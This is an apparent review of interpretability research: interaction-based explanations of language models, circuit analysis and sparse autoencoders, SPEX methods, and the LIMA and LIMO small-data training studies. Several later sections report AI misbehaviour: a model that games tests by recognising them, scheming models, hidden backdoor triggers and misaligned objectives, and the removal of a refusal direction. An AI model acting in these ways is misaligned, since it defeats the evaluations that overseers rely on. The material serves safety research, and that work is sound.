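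These definitions make memorization and reasoning measurable, but they don't fully match the ordinary meanings of the words. Context that names a particular film may just help the model recall a fact about it, and the resulting change would still count as reasoning. Working out an answer from a question without context would count only as memorization.

### Four studies from 2026

The four studies below use models with public parameters. Zhang's lab wrote the first two with outside co-authors. Researchers at Tongji University, including Zhang's former co-author Wen Shen, wrote the other two.

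| Study | Models | Text | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May | five models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | emotion labels, legal questions, general instructions | first token of the answer |
| Lou and colleagues, June | 16 models, up to about 14 billion | financial text and Wikipedia | one next token |
| Wang and colleagues, July | GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models, up to 13 billion | general instructions | the whole reference answer |
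| Qin and colleagues, August | 50 models, 0.5 to 72 billion | mainly multiple-choice questions | the correct answer's token |

### Fine-tuning removes interactions, then adds them

Some researchers have found supervised fine-tuning (SFT) essential for getting large language models to follow instructions, while others have found that it causes overfitting and damages abilities the models already had. Zhang and colleagues argue that both happen, at different stages of the same training run.

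The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in seven runs. Four runs used GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions. Two used legal questions, and one used Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They trained with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

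During each run, the researchers compared the model's current salient interactions with those it had at the start. They counted an interaction as preserved if it had stayed salient throughout, removed if it was salient at the start but no longer was, and newly emerged if it was salient now but had not been salient throughout.

Most of the removed interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, and almost none of them appeared in a comparison model. The few interactions that emerged during this stage were more likely to appear in the comparison model. Later in training, as the gap between training and test loss widened, many new high-order interactions emerged, similar to those removed earlier. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases the comparison model shared more than half of their total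 effect. They also kept growing stronger after the first stage.

This resembles the two phases the lab had found in networks trained from scratch. But these models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the study shows the effects of fine-tuning a finished chatbot on a narrower task, not how SFT first turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

The early stage is also longer than it sounds. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000, which is more than one pass through GoEmotions and about four through Dolly. The stage looks short partly because the runs lasted 30 passes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small number of examples is enough to remove much of the noise, but they didn't vary the size of the training set, so this isn't a direct test of less-is-more training.

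#### Are the removed interactions noise?

The researchers call the removed interactions noise partly because the positive and negative effects almost cancel. They measure this with a ratio $\rho$, which, like $\eta$ in the lab's work on sparsity, is the fraction of the total strength that remains after cancellation. For the removed interactions, $\rho$ was close to 0.

However, cancellation doesn't always indicate noise. Suppose "good" raises the score for a positive review by 2, and the interaction between "not" and "good" lowers it by 2. Then $\rho$ is 0, but both effects are meaningful, and the second is how the model handles the negation.

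Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the target token from one group of interactions at a time. Preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than removed ones, which they take as evidence that these are the main basis for the model's predictions. But this test largely measures cancellation again, because they add up the effects in a group and convert the total into a probability. A group whose effects cancel to 0 always gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69, while a group whose effects add up to 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of about 0.05.

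The comparison with another model has a different problem, because the researchers had fine-tuned that model on the same data. An interaction that both models had at first and lost during fine-tuning would be missing from the comparison model, so it would count as specific to one model. Comparing the two models before fine-tuning would avoid this. The definition of "preserved" also matters, because an interaction has to stay above the threshold at every measurement. This favours strong interactions, which may be more likely to appear in other models anyway.

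The timing of the new interactions is harder to explain away. If they do appear when a model starts to overfit, they could help developers decide when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues proposed this use but didn't test it. Testing it would require stopping some training runs when the new interactions appeared, stopping others when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, and comparing the resulting models.

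### Do different models use the same interactions?

Lou and colleagues gave pairs of models the same text and compared their interactions for the same next token. They used 20 samples from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. They extracted each model's interactions separately, which avoids the bias of the lab's joint search.

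For a given token, models had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions tended to be stronger, involve fewer words and push the score in the same direction.

If two models each had 80 salient interactions picked at random from about 2,000, they would share about three by chance, and one or two of these would also match in sign. The upper end of the range is far above this level, but the lower end is not. The chance level is also higher for low-order interactions.

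To measure how much of the score comes from shared interactions, Lou and colleagues add up their effects to get $v_{\text{shared}}$, do the same for the others to get $v_{\text{non}}$, and calculate

$$\kappa = \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non}}|}.$$

Lou and colleagues then average this measure over the samples and over the two models in a pair. Among newer models, such as Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the average ranged from 61 to 77 percent. Earlier or weaker models had lower averages. The researchers suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

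These percentages are calculated after positive and negative effects have cancelled, so a high $\kappa$ doesn't mean that most of what two models do is the same. Suppose a model has one shared effect of +3 and unshared effects of +5 and −4. The unshared effects add up to only 1, so $\kappa$ is 75 percent, although the shared interaction makes up only a quarter of the total strength.

The comparison between older and newer models isn't entirely fair. Two of the models with low similarity, BERT and RoBERTa, learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, and their low values may come more from this difference in training than from weaker abilities. Among the newer models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is built on a Llama model, so similarity between the two is expected. Lou and colleagues also found high similarity across unrelated families, which is better evidence of convergence.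 But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and the study can't separate the effect of shared data from that of greater ability.

The way the token was chosen also makes agreement between the models more likely. For each pair, the researchers ranked all tokens by each model's score and chose the one with the best combined rank. This makes the comparison possible, but it leaves out cases where the two models would give quite different answers, which may be the most interesting cases for safety.

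Lou and colleagues hope that people could eventually use shared patterns to calibrate models against one another, much as people check their own reasoning by talking to others. This would require evidence that shared patterns are more often correct than unshared ones. The study measured agreement, not correctness, and two models can share a stereotype or a common misconception as easily as a fact.

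### Distillation and a training penalty

Wang and colleagues compared six ways of distilling a large teacher model into a smaller student, using Dolly as training data. They masked up to 13 words of each instruction, which can take 8,192 runs per example, and calculated only AND interactions.

Wang and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all interactions are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the strength. Student models had higher values after distillation than before, mainly because distillation weakened complex interactions, defined as those involving at least a third of the words.

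The students also became somewhat more like their teachers. The smallest GPT-2 student shared 19.8 percent of the strongest tenth of its interactions with its teacher before distillation, and between 23.1 and 27.0 percent afterwards, depending on the method. For LLaMA-7B, the share rose from 21.4 percent to between 21.6 and 31.6 percent. Random selection would give about 10 percent. Some methods did increase the overlap, but more than two thirds of each student's strongest interactions still differed from its teacher's.

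Models that Wang and colleagues trained with ordinary SFT did not become as sparse. This seems to conflict with the finding that SFT mostly removes interactions. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues examined models after training had finished, when overfitted interactions would have had time to appear, according to Zhang and colleagues. The two studies also started from different kinds of model and used different scores, so neither refutes the other.

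The results only partly support the idea that complex interactions are mostly noise. The best distillation methods weakened complex interactions overall, but their student models also shared more of the strongest complex ones with the teacher. The correlation between this overlap and the quality of the student's answers was about 0.81, compared with 0.34 for simple interactions. It seems that some complex interactions are worth keeping but are hard to distinguish from the rest.

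This is the only one of the four studies that used interactions to change how a model learns. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on complex interactions to the distillation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[|I(S)|\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the original loss, the average covers complex interactions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty improved scores in most settings, including on three sets of instructions that the students had not trained on. They graded answers by their overlap with a reference text and by asking GPT-5 for a mark. The penalty added between 3 and 11 percent to the training time in the cases they timed. A much larger $\lambda$ made the students worse, apparently because it also weakened useful interactions that they had learned from the teacher.

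Computing every complex interaction during training would be far too slow, so Wang and colleagues divide the words at random into two or three large groups and calculate interactions between the groups. This shortcut seems to change what the penalty measures. If each group acts as one variable, its effect is the change in score when all its words appear, which includes the effects of single words and pairs inside the group. The penalty may therefore weaken simple interactions as well, and some of its benefit could come from making the model less sensitive to its input overall. Comparing the penalty with one on randomly chosen interactions of all sizes would help to settle this.

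### Prompt sensitivity

Small changes in the format of a prompt can change a model's answer. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a model asked which animal does not lay eggs switched from the correct option to a wrong one when "Answers" in the prompt was replaced with "ANSWERS". They studied how much such changes affect the interactions among the words of the question and its options.

They used questions from ARC and MMLU, two standard multiple-choice tests, and wrote five templates that differed only in capital letters, colons and the punctuation after option letters. For each pair of templates, they calculated the relative change in every interaction that was salient under at least one of them:

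$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the interaction's effects under the two templates. The average over interactions, questions and pairs of templates is the model's prompt sensitivity. In the egg question, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" changed from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of only 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives 2, the highest possible value.

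The measure assigns 2 to any interaction whose effect changes sign, however small the effect, so a change from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one from 1 to −1. It also does not weight interactions by how much they contribute to the answer, so many weak interactions can outweigh a few strong ones.

Across the 50 models, sensitivity ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and nearly all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than their base versions. Adding one worked example to the prompt usually helped considerably, and further examples helped less. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even among models that used similar numbers of parameters per token.

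All four factors mainly affected low-order interactions, which were already the most stable. High-order interactions remained highly sensitive. The results were similar for open-ended instructions, and when Qin and colleagues paraphrased instructions or changed their order. They attribute the difference between base and instruction-following models to SFT. But developers often use reinforcement learning on instruction-following models too, and comparing the released versions can't separate its effects from those of SFT.

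#### Does this reveal a hidden fault?

When changing the template altered the answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7 percent stayed stable in both sign and size. In the case studies where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions were still unstable. Qin and colleagues conclude that interactions reveal instability that cannot be seen from the answers alone.

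This is the closest any of the four 2026 studies comes to catching a fault that output testing would miss. Confirming it would require showing that models with steady answers but unstable interactions are more likely to fail later, for example on a sixth template. The study's main experiments don't test this. The study does find that models with unstable interactions tend to give less consistent answers, which supports the measure, but ordinary output tests can already detect inconsistent answers.

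Some of the instability may also come from the calculation. Qin and colleagues use the lab's search for a short combination of AND and OR interactions, and repeating that search on the same model can give quite different lists. A good control would be to repeat the search on an unchanged prompt and subtract the resulting instability. Without this control, one can't tell how much of the 60 to 80 percent comes from the new template. The search is less likely to explain why larger models are steadier, since the same procedure applies to all of them.

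A simpler test would compare the probabilities a model gives its answers under different templates. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.95 under one template and 0.55 under another chooses the same answer both times, but is clearly less confident the second time. This test needs only one run per template, so interactions would need to predict failures better than a drop in probability does.

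### Short texts and small models

The studies cover very small parts of what language models do. Lou and colleagues choose ten words at random, which in a long prompt may not include the ones that matter most. Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough to explain a prediction, but researchers still have to find those pieces, and methods for longer inputs could help.

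The first token of an answer is a reasonable target when the answer is an emotion label. For a legal question or an open-ended instruction, the first token may be just the opening word of a paragraph, and explaining why a model begins with "The" reveals little about its conclusion. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the whole reference answer. However, they average the score over its tokens, so a wrong number or name in a long answer may hardly change the result. They also score a fixed answer rather than one the model wrote.

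Most of the models studied are small by 2026 standards, and none is a closed model from a leading company. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, was used only in the study of prompt sensitivity. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models. Outsiders could apply the method to a closed model only if its developer let them mask words and see the probability of the chosen token, which ordinary chat access doesn't provide.

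Long written reasoning is harder to explain. Current models often write hundreds or thousands of words before they answer. A researcher could treat this text as part of the prompt and mask words in it to see how the final answer depends on them. This wouldn't show why the model wrote those words, or whether it would have reached the same answer another way. Lou and colleagues suggest following interactions from one generated token to the next. With ten variables, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would require about a million runs of the model and produce 1,000 separate lists of interactions, which someone would still have to connect into an explanation.

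## How does this approach compare with circuit analysis as a safety tool?

Interactions show which combinations of inputs change a model's output. Circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, looks for the steps inside the network that produce that output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Masking words in the prompt might reveal a strong AND interaction among "capital", "state" and "Dallas". But that interaction could be the same whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorized that "Austin" follows sentences like this one. To tell which happened, a researcher would look for an internal representation of Texas, suppress it, and see whether the model still answers "Austin".

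### How researchers trace a circuit

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations, the values it computes at its intermediate layers. The SAE rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to imitate the input-output behaviour of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

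Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, uses features that read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting these transcoders in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model that is easier to follow. For a single prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. The contribution of node $s$ to node $t$ is

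$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. These contributions add up because the researchers hold the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at the values from the original run.

Researchers delete the weak connections and then group and label the remaining features, which takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate this step with a language model and reports tests on 15 graphs from one model. To check the resulting circuit, researchers suppress or amplify features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

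An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its accuracy depends on how closely the replacement matches the original. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also cites a set of interpreted circuits with a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 usually means that a circuit performs as well as the whole model. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention through interactions between internal features.

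In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, an essay about this line of work, compares the resulting circuits with a well-known one from 2022. The 2022 circuit involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while the new ones explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, a developer has to train such a model from scratch.

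### The case for each approach

The lab's main argument against explaining individual neurons is that interactions carry over better between models. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In both pairs, interactions of one or two words overlapped the most.

Interactions between input words make it easier to compare models from different companies, because both models can read the same words, while a neuron in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. An auditor also needs only the token probabilities, not the model's parameters. The comparison with neurons is somewhat dated, though, since circuit researchers turned to learned features partly because neurons were poor units. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to learn such features, can miss most of the true ones. In a synthetic test where the true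 features were known, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them, as reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The interaction method doesn't require training a dictionary of features, but its results depend on the baseline and the choice of basis.

The main argument for circuit analysis is that some safety questions are about the internal causes of a model's behaviour. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* gives the example of scheming, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other goals. A scheming model and an honest one may behave identically in every test that people think to run. The essay compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing a few values, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. It also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more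 likely to notice when it is about to fail.

The best practical example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, a technique called steering, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Masking can't directly remove this recognition, although it can remove words that hint at a test.

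Side effects of steering could cause some of the misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The example is also better evidence for the value of access to a model's internals than for circuit analysis. The researchers got the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without tracing a circuit, and SAEs did no better.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

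In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in prompts. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data.

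A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

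Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to find circuits, disputed the conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier restricted to a few understandable concepts doesn't necessarily generalize better. The team replied that such a large gap still counted against SAEs, and that it had also based its decision on other failed work, such as attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

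By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had also changed its wider approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging interpretability by its results on measurable tasks connected to safety, instead of aiming for complete understanding. The team thinks it spent too much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing what a given error meant for practical use. It still considers SAEs valuable for discovering things researchers weren't looking for.

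This criticism applies at least as much to interactions. Zhang's lab mostly reports the same two quantities, namely how few interactions are salient and how closely they fit the scores. It is hard to tell from an $R^2$ of 0.997 how likely the method is to catch a dangerous model. SAE researchers have at least compared their method with strong alternatives on practical tasks and published the results where it did worse.

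AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and doubts that mechanistic interpretability can achieve its goal. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so an explanation that fits in a paragraph must leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases where risks often arise. The article recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Interactions avoid part of this objection because they explain one output on one input rather than summarizing the model. However, a list of interactions for one prompt may reveal little about the next.

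*An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends circuit analysis but concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures and gradually tighten them. A critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The critic also mentioned self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, so an important part can look unimportant.

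*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the complaint that the field has produced too little for the effort by giving examples of useful results, such as a discovery about special tokens that improved image models. These examples are good evidence that studying a network's internals can be useful, but the gains were mostly in performance. Marks makes an argument that is more relevant to safety. He has long thought that approximate understanding provides most of the value, so he never expected SAEs to find a model's "true" features.

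### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX can search for interactions among about 1,000 inputs because it relies on only a few Fourier terms being large. For a set $T$, the Fourier coefficient is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S),$$

where $S$ is the set of visible inputs. Computing this directly requires every masked version. Kang and colleagues instead choose masks with a regular structure, so that a calculation on a modest number of scores gives the sum of many coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one.

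To identify which set $T$ the large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some inputs toggled, so that visible ones become masked and masked ones visible. The coefficient changes sign if the toggled group contains an odd number of the inputs in $T$. Toggling 1,000 inputs one at a time would reveal $T$ but take 1,000 repeats. Kang and colleagues need only about 50 repeats because they choose the groups with an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The algorithm then subtracts the coefficients it has found, which isolates more of the remaining ones.

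The results can be converted into the lab's AND interactions:

$$I(T) = (-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S \supseteq T} F(S).$$

The factor in front is why AND interactions amplify noise.

On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted a model's outputs on new random masks up to 20 percent better than methods that give each input a single number. On short inputs, it was competitive with methods that check every possible interaction up to a given size. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. However, as with the lab's $R^2$, the scores mostly reflect heavily masked text, since a random mask on a 1,000-word text almost always hides between 450 and 550 words.

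Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a trick question. They told it that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The correct answer was "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP, the Shapley-based attribution method, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever".

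*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the researchers changed the input in a new way and the behaviour changed as expected. It is still a single example, and a test that changed only "pulling" and "lever" would also be useful.

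SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100. ProxySPEX uses decision trees to reduce this to about a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues found a speedup of about threefold for a small sentiment classifier and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions.

The trees work well because large coefficients tend to be nested, but some of this nesting comes from the Fourier representation itself. If a score is 1 when three particular words are all visible and 0 otherwise, there is one AND interaction but eight Fourier terms, one for each subset of the three words, all of strength 1/8. The nesting therefore doesn't mean that any two of the words have an effect without the third.

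SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse, and it may need too many runs for a slow or expensive model. ProxySPEX struggles when interactions are sparse but not nested. In a simulation with ten random Fourier terms of five inputs each, no single input had an average effect, so the trees had no good input to split on first. Kang, Butler and their colleagues also acknowledge that people find long lists of interactions difficult to interpret.

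#### Using both approaches together

Butler and colleagues call finding the important inputs a "vital precursor and complement" to working out how a model computes with them. One could use ProxySPEX to find the few sentences that matter in a long document and then trace a circuit on those. This could save a lot of work, since attribution graphs require a lot of computation for long prompts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses these graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. However, a model may process the shortened text differently than the full document.

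Researchers can also measure interactions between a model's internal parts. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B as the inputs and accuracy on history questions as the score. They switched off 5,000 random combinations of heads, which took about two and a half hours, and used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models answered more held-out questions correctly than models pruned with a method that ignores interactions. In later layers, more of the effect came from interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer. Switching off several heads at once might also help with self-repair, where a backup takes over from a disabled part, because it can disable both together. This method doesn't show what the heads compute, so researchers would still need circuit analysis for that.

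### Comparison on four safety tasks

| Task | Evidence for interactions | Evidence for methods that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden trigger | an argument, plus the trolley example | a test with a hidden objective, not a trigger |
| Finding reliance on a forbidden cue | a test on legal models | tests, though simple methods also did well |
| Detecting deception | an argument | a test of steering against test recognition |
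| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | tests on masked versions of the same input | tests of particular mechanisms |

#### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a particular word or combination of words appears. If an auditor already has a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour, interactions should be well suited to finding the cause. Although a 100-word text contains 161,700 sets of three words, all three words of a trigger will be visible in about one random mask in eight. Long triggers are harder to find because all the words of a ten-word trigger would be visible in only about one mask in 1,000, or five times in 5,000 runs.

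Masking only removes words, so it can't reveal a trigger that isn't in the prompt. Internal methods might, if the dictionary contains a feature for the trigger or the behaviour. In the closest test, an audit summarized by Adam Jermyn, researchers trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Google DeepMind cites extracting a hidden goal as a success of SAEs. But Marks notes that searching by meaning was also a good baseline in this audit, which makes the success less impressive.

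A direct comparison would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could plant triggers of different lengths in copies of an open model, give one team the token probabilities and another the parameters, and count the triggers each team finds.

#### Forbidden cues

The lab's study of legal models is a real test of this task, and it found that the models relied on forbidden phrases even when their judgments were correct. Smith and colleagues, by comparison, used SAEs to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences to get the right answer for the wrong reason. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods.

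Marks thinks internal methods are more valuable for removing a cue than for finding it. He and others worked on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words also worked well, which Marks says made him less confident that the method will work on harder problems.

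That result is encouraging for methods based on masking, at least when the cue is a few explicit words. If dozens of small hints throughout a document suggest a person's gender, ten variables won't cover them, and masking any one hint may have little effect. An internal feature that combines the hints would then be much more convenient, if the model has one and the SAE finds it.

#### Deception

Internal access has the clearest advantage in detecting deception, because two models can have the same interactions even though one is honest and the other is behaving well only to pass the test. Interactions could still help if the deception depends on something in the prompt. For example, if the phrase "nobody will check this" strongly affects whether a model reports its mistakes, masking it should reveal the effect. This use is plausible, but so far only an argument supports it.

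The Sonnet 4.5 case involved a real model, but it tested steering rather than circuits. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuits more directly. It examines unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. It builds a small circuit graph for each sentence of the reasoning so that researchers can compare the written steps with the internal ones. Unfaithful reasoning isn't always deceptive, since a model may describe its own computation poorly.

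#### New inputs

Interactions predict a model's scores on masked versions of the same input very well, but this doesn't show that they can predict its response to a different prompt. They did so in the trolley example, though only four words were replaced and the meaning hardly changed.

Internal methods have passed some tests of individual mechanisms. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers have confirmed that it does. In preliminary work, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. These methods can predict the effects of some interventions, but they can't yet forecast how an unmodified model will act in situations unlike those researchers have studied.

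## How few examples can teach a model to behave or to reason?

GAIR's best-known work is on how little data a developer needs to change what a language model does. The idea comes from LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a 2023 project led by researchers at Meta that Liu joined while at Carnegie Mellon.

### Learning to answer like an assistant

In 2023, developers often fine-tuned chatbots on millions of examples and then used reinforcement learning on people's preferences. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning.

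LIMA is based on the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, provided the questions vary widely and the answers share one style.

The researchers took 400 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They added 50 examples from a collection of standard language tasks and 200 prompts that they wrote and answered themselves.

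The researchers' rules for selecting Stack Exchange examples are simple enough to copy. In each forum, they took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and considered only the top answer. It needed a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and it couldn't use the first person or refer to other answers. The top answer to a cooking question could have 2,000 characters, a score of 40 and good advice, but it would still fail if it began "I always salt the water", because the researchers wanted the style of an AI assistant.

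Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from early 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's DaVinci003.

The comparison with Alpaca is better evidence about the data, because Zhou and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers. Alpaca's developers had collected their examples automatically, so the result shows that a few carefully chosen examples can beat many collected with less care. Training on 52,000 carefully chosen examples might still work better than training on 1,000.

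In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, ChatGPT graded answers on a six-point scale. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality raised the average grade by half a point compared with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Adding more examples brought little improvement unless the prompts also became more varied.

The test prompts were not fully independent of the training data. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge significant contact between the people who wrote training prompts and those who wrote test prompts. They also graded 50 answers by hand and found that 12 percent failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that didn't, the failure rate was 20 percent, which is not much worse given the small sample.

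A few added examples could also change particular behaviours. LIMA's training set contained no conversations with several turns, and adding 30 of them greatly improved the model's ability to hold one. For safety, the researchers included 13 harmful or toxic requests with answers that partly or fully refused and explained why. These examples taught the model a general habit of refusing, but it was far from reliable. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

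### Learning to reason

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the less-is-more hypothesis from styles of answering to reasoning, which seems harder to teach because a competition mathematics problem requires a long chain of correct steps. For a few examples to be enough, the model must already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the examples must show it how to work through a problem at length. Long written reasoning gives the model room to use what it knows.

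The paper's figures changed between versions. The original used 817 examples, and GAIR's *LIMO* (2025), the project's page on GitHub, dates the current 800-example version to July 2025. That version gives the following procedure:

1. Collect tens of millions of mathematics problems with known answers, from school exercises to competitions.
2. Give each one to a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and discard it if the model gets it right within four attempts.
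3. Give each remaining problem to a stronger reasoning model 32 times, and keep it if the model succeeds one to three times. This leaves 2,125 problems.
4. Check for overlap with the test questions.
5. Have three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, write several solutions to each problem, and keep the solution with the highest quality score.
6. Rank the problems by that score and take the top 800.

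For example, a geometry problem that the small model fails four times would stay if the stronger model solved it in 2 of 32 attempts. It would drop out as too easy if the stronger model solved it 12 times. It would also drop out if the stronger model never solved it, which probably helps to remove problems with wrong answer keys.

The quality score measures quality only crudely. Length makes up 30 percent of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" 20 percent, tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might" 25 percent, and connectives such as "therefore" and "since" 25 percent. The word counts are relative to the length of the text. The score measures whether a solution reads like careful work, because a program can compute it without following the mathematics.

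The score did predict which solutions were useful for training. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems, sorted their correct solutions into five levels by score, and trained a separate model on each level. Models trained on higher levels did better on both tests. Length might explain part of this, since Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that training on the 1,000 longest responses could beat training on LIMA's carefully selected examples.

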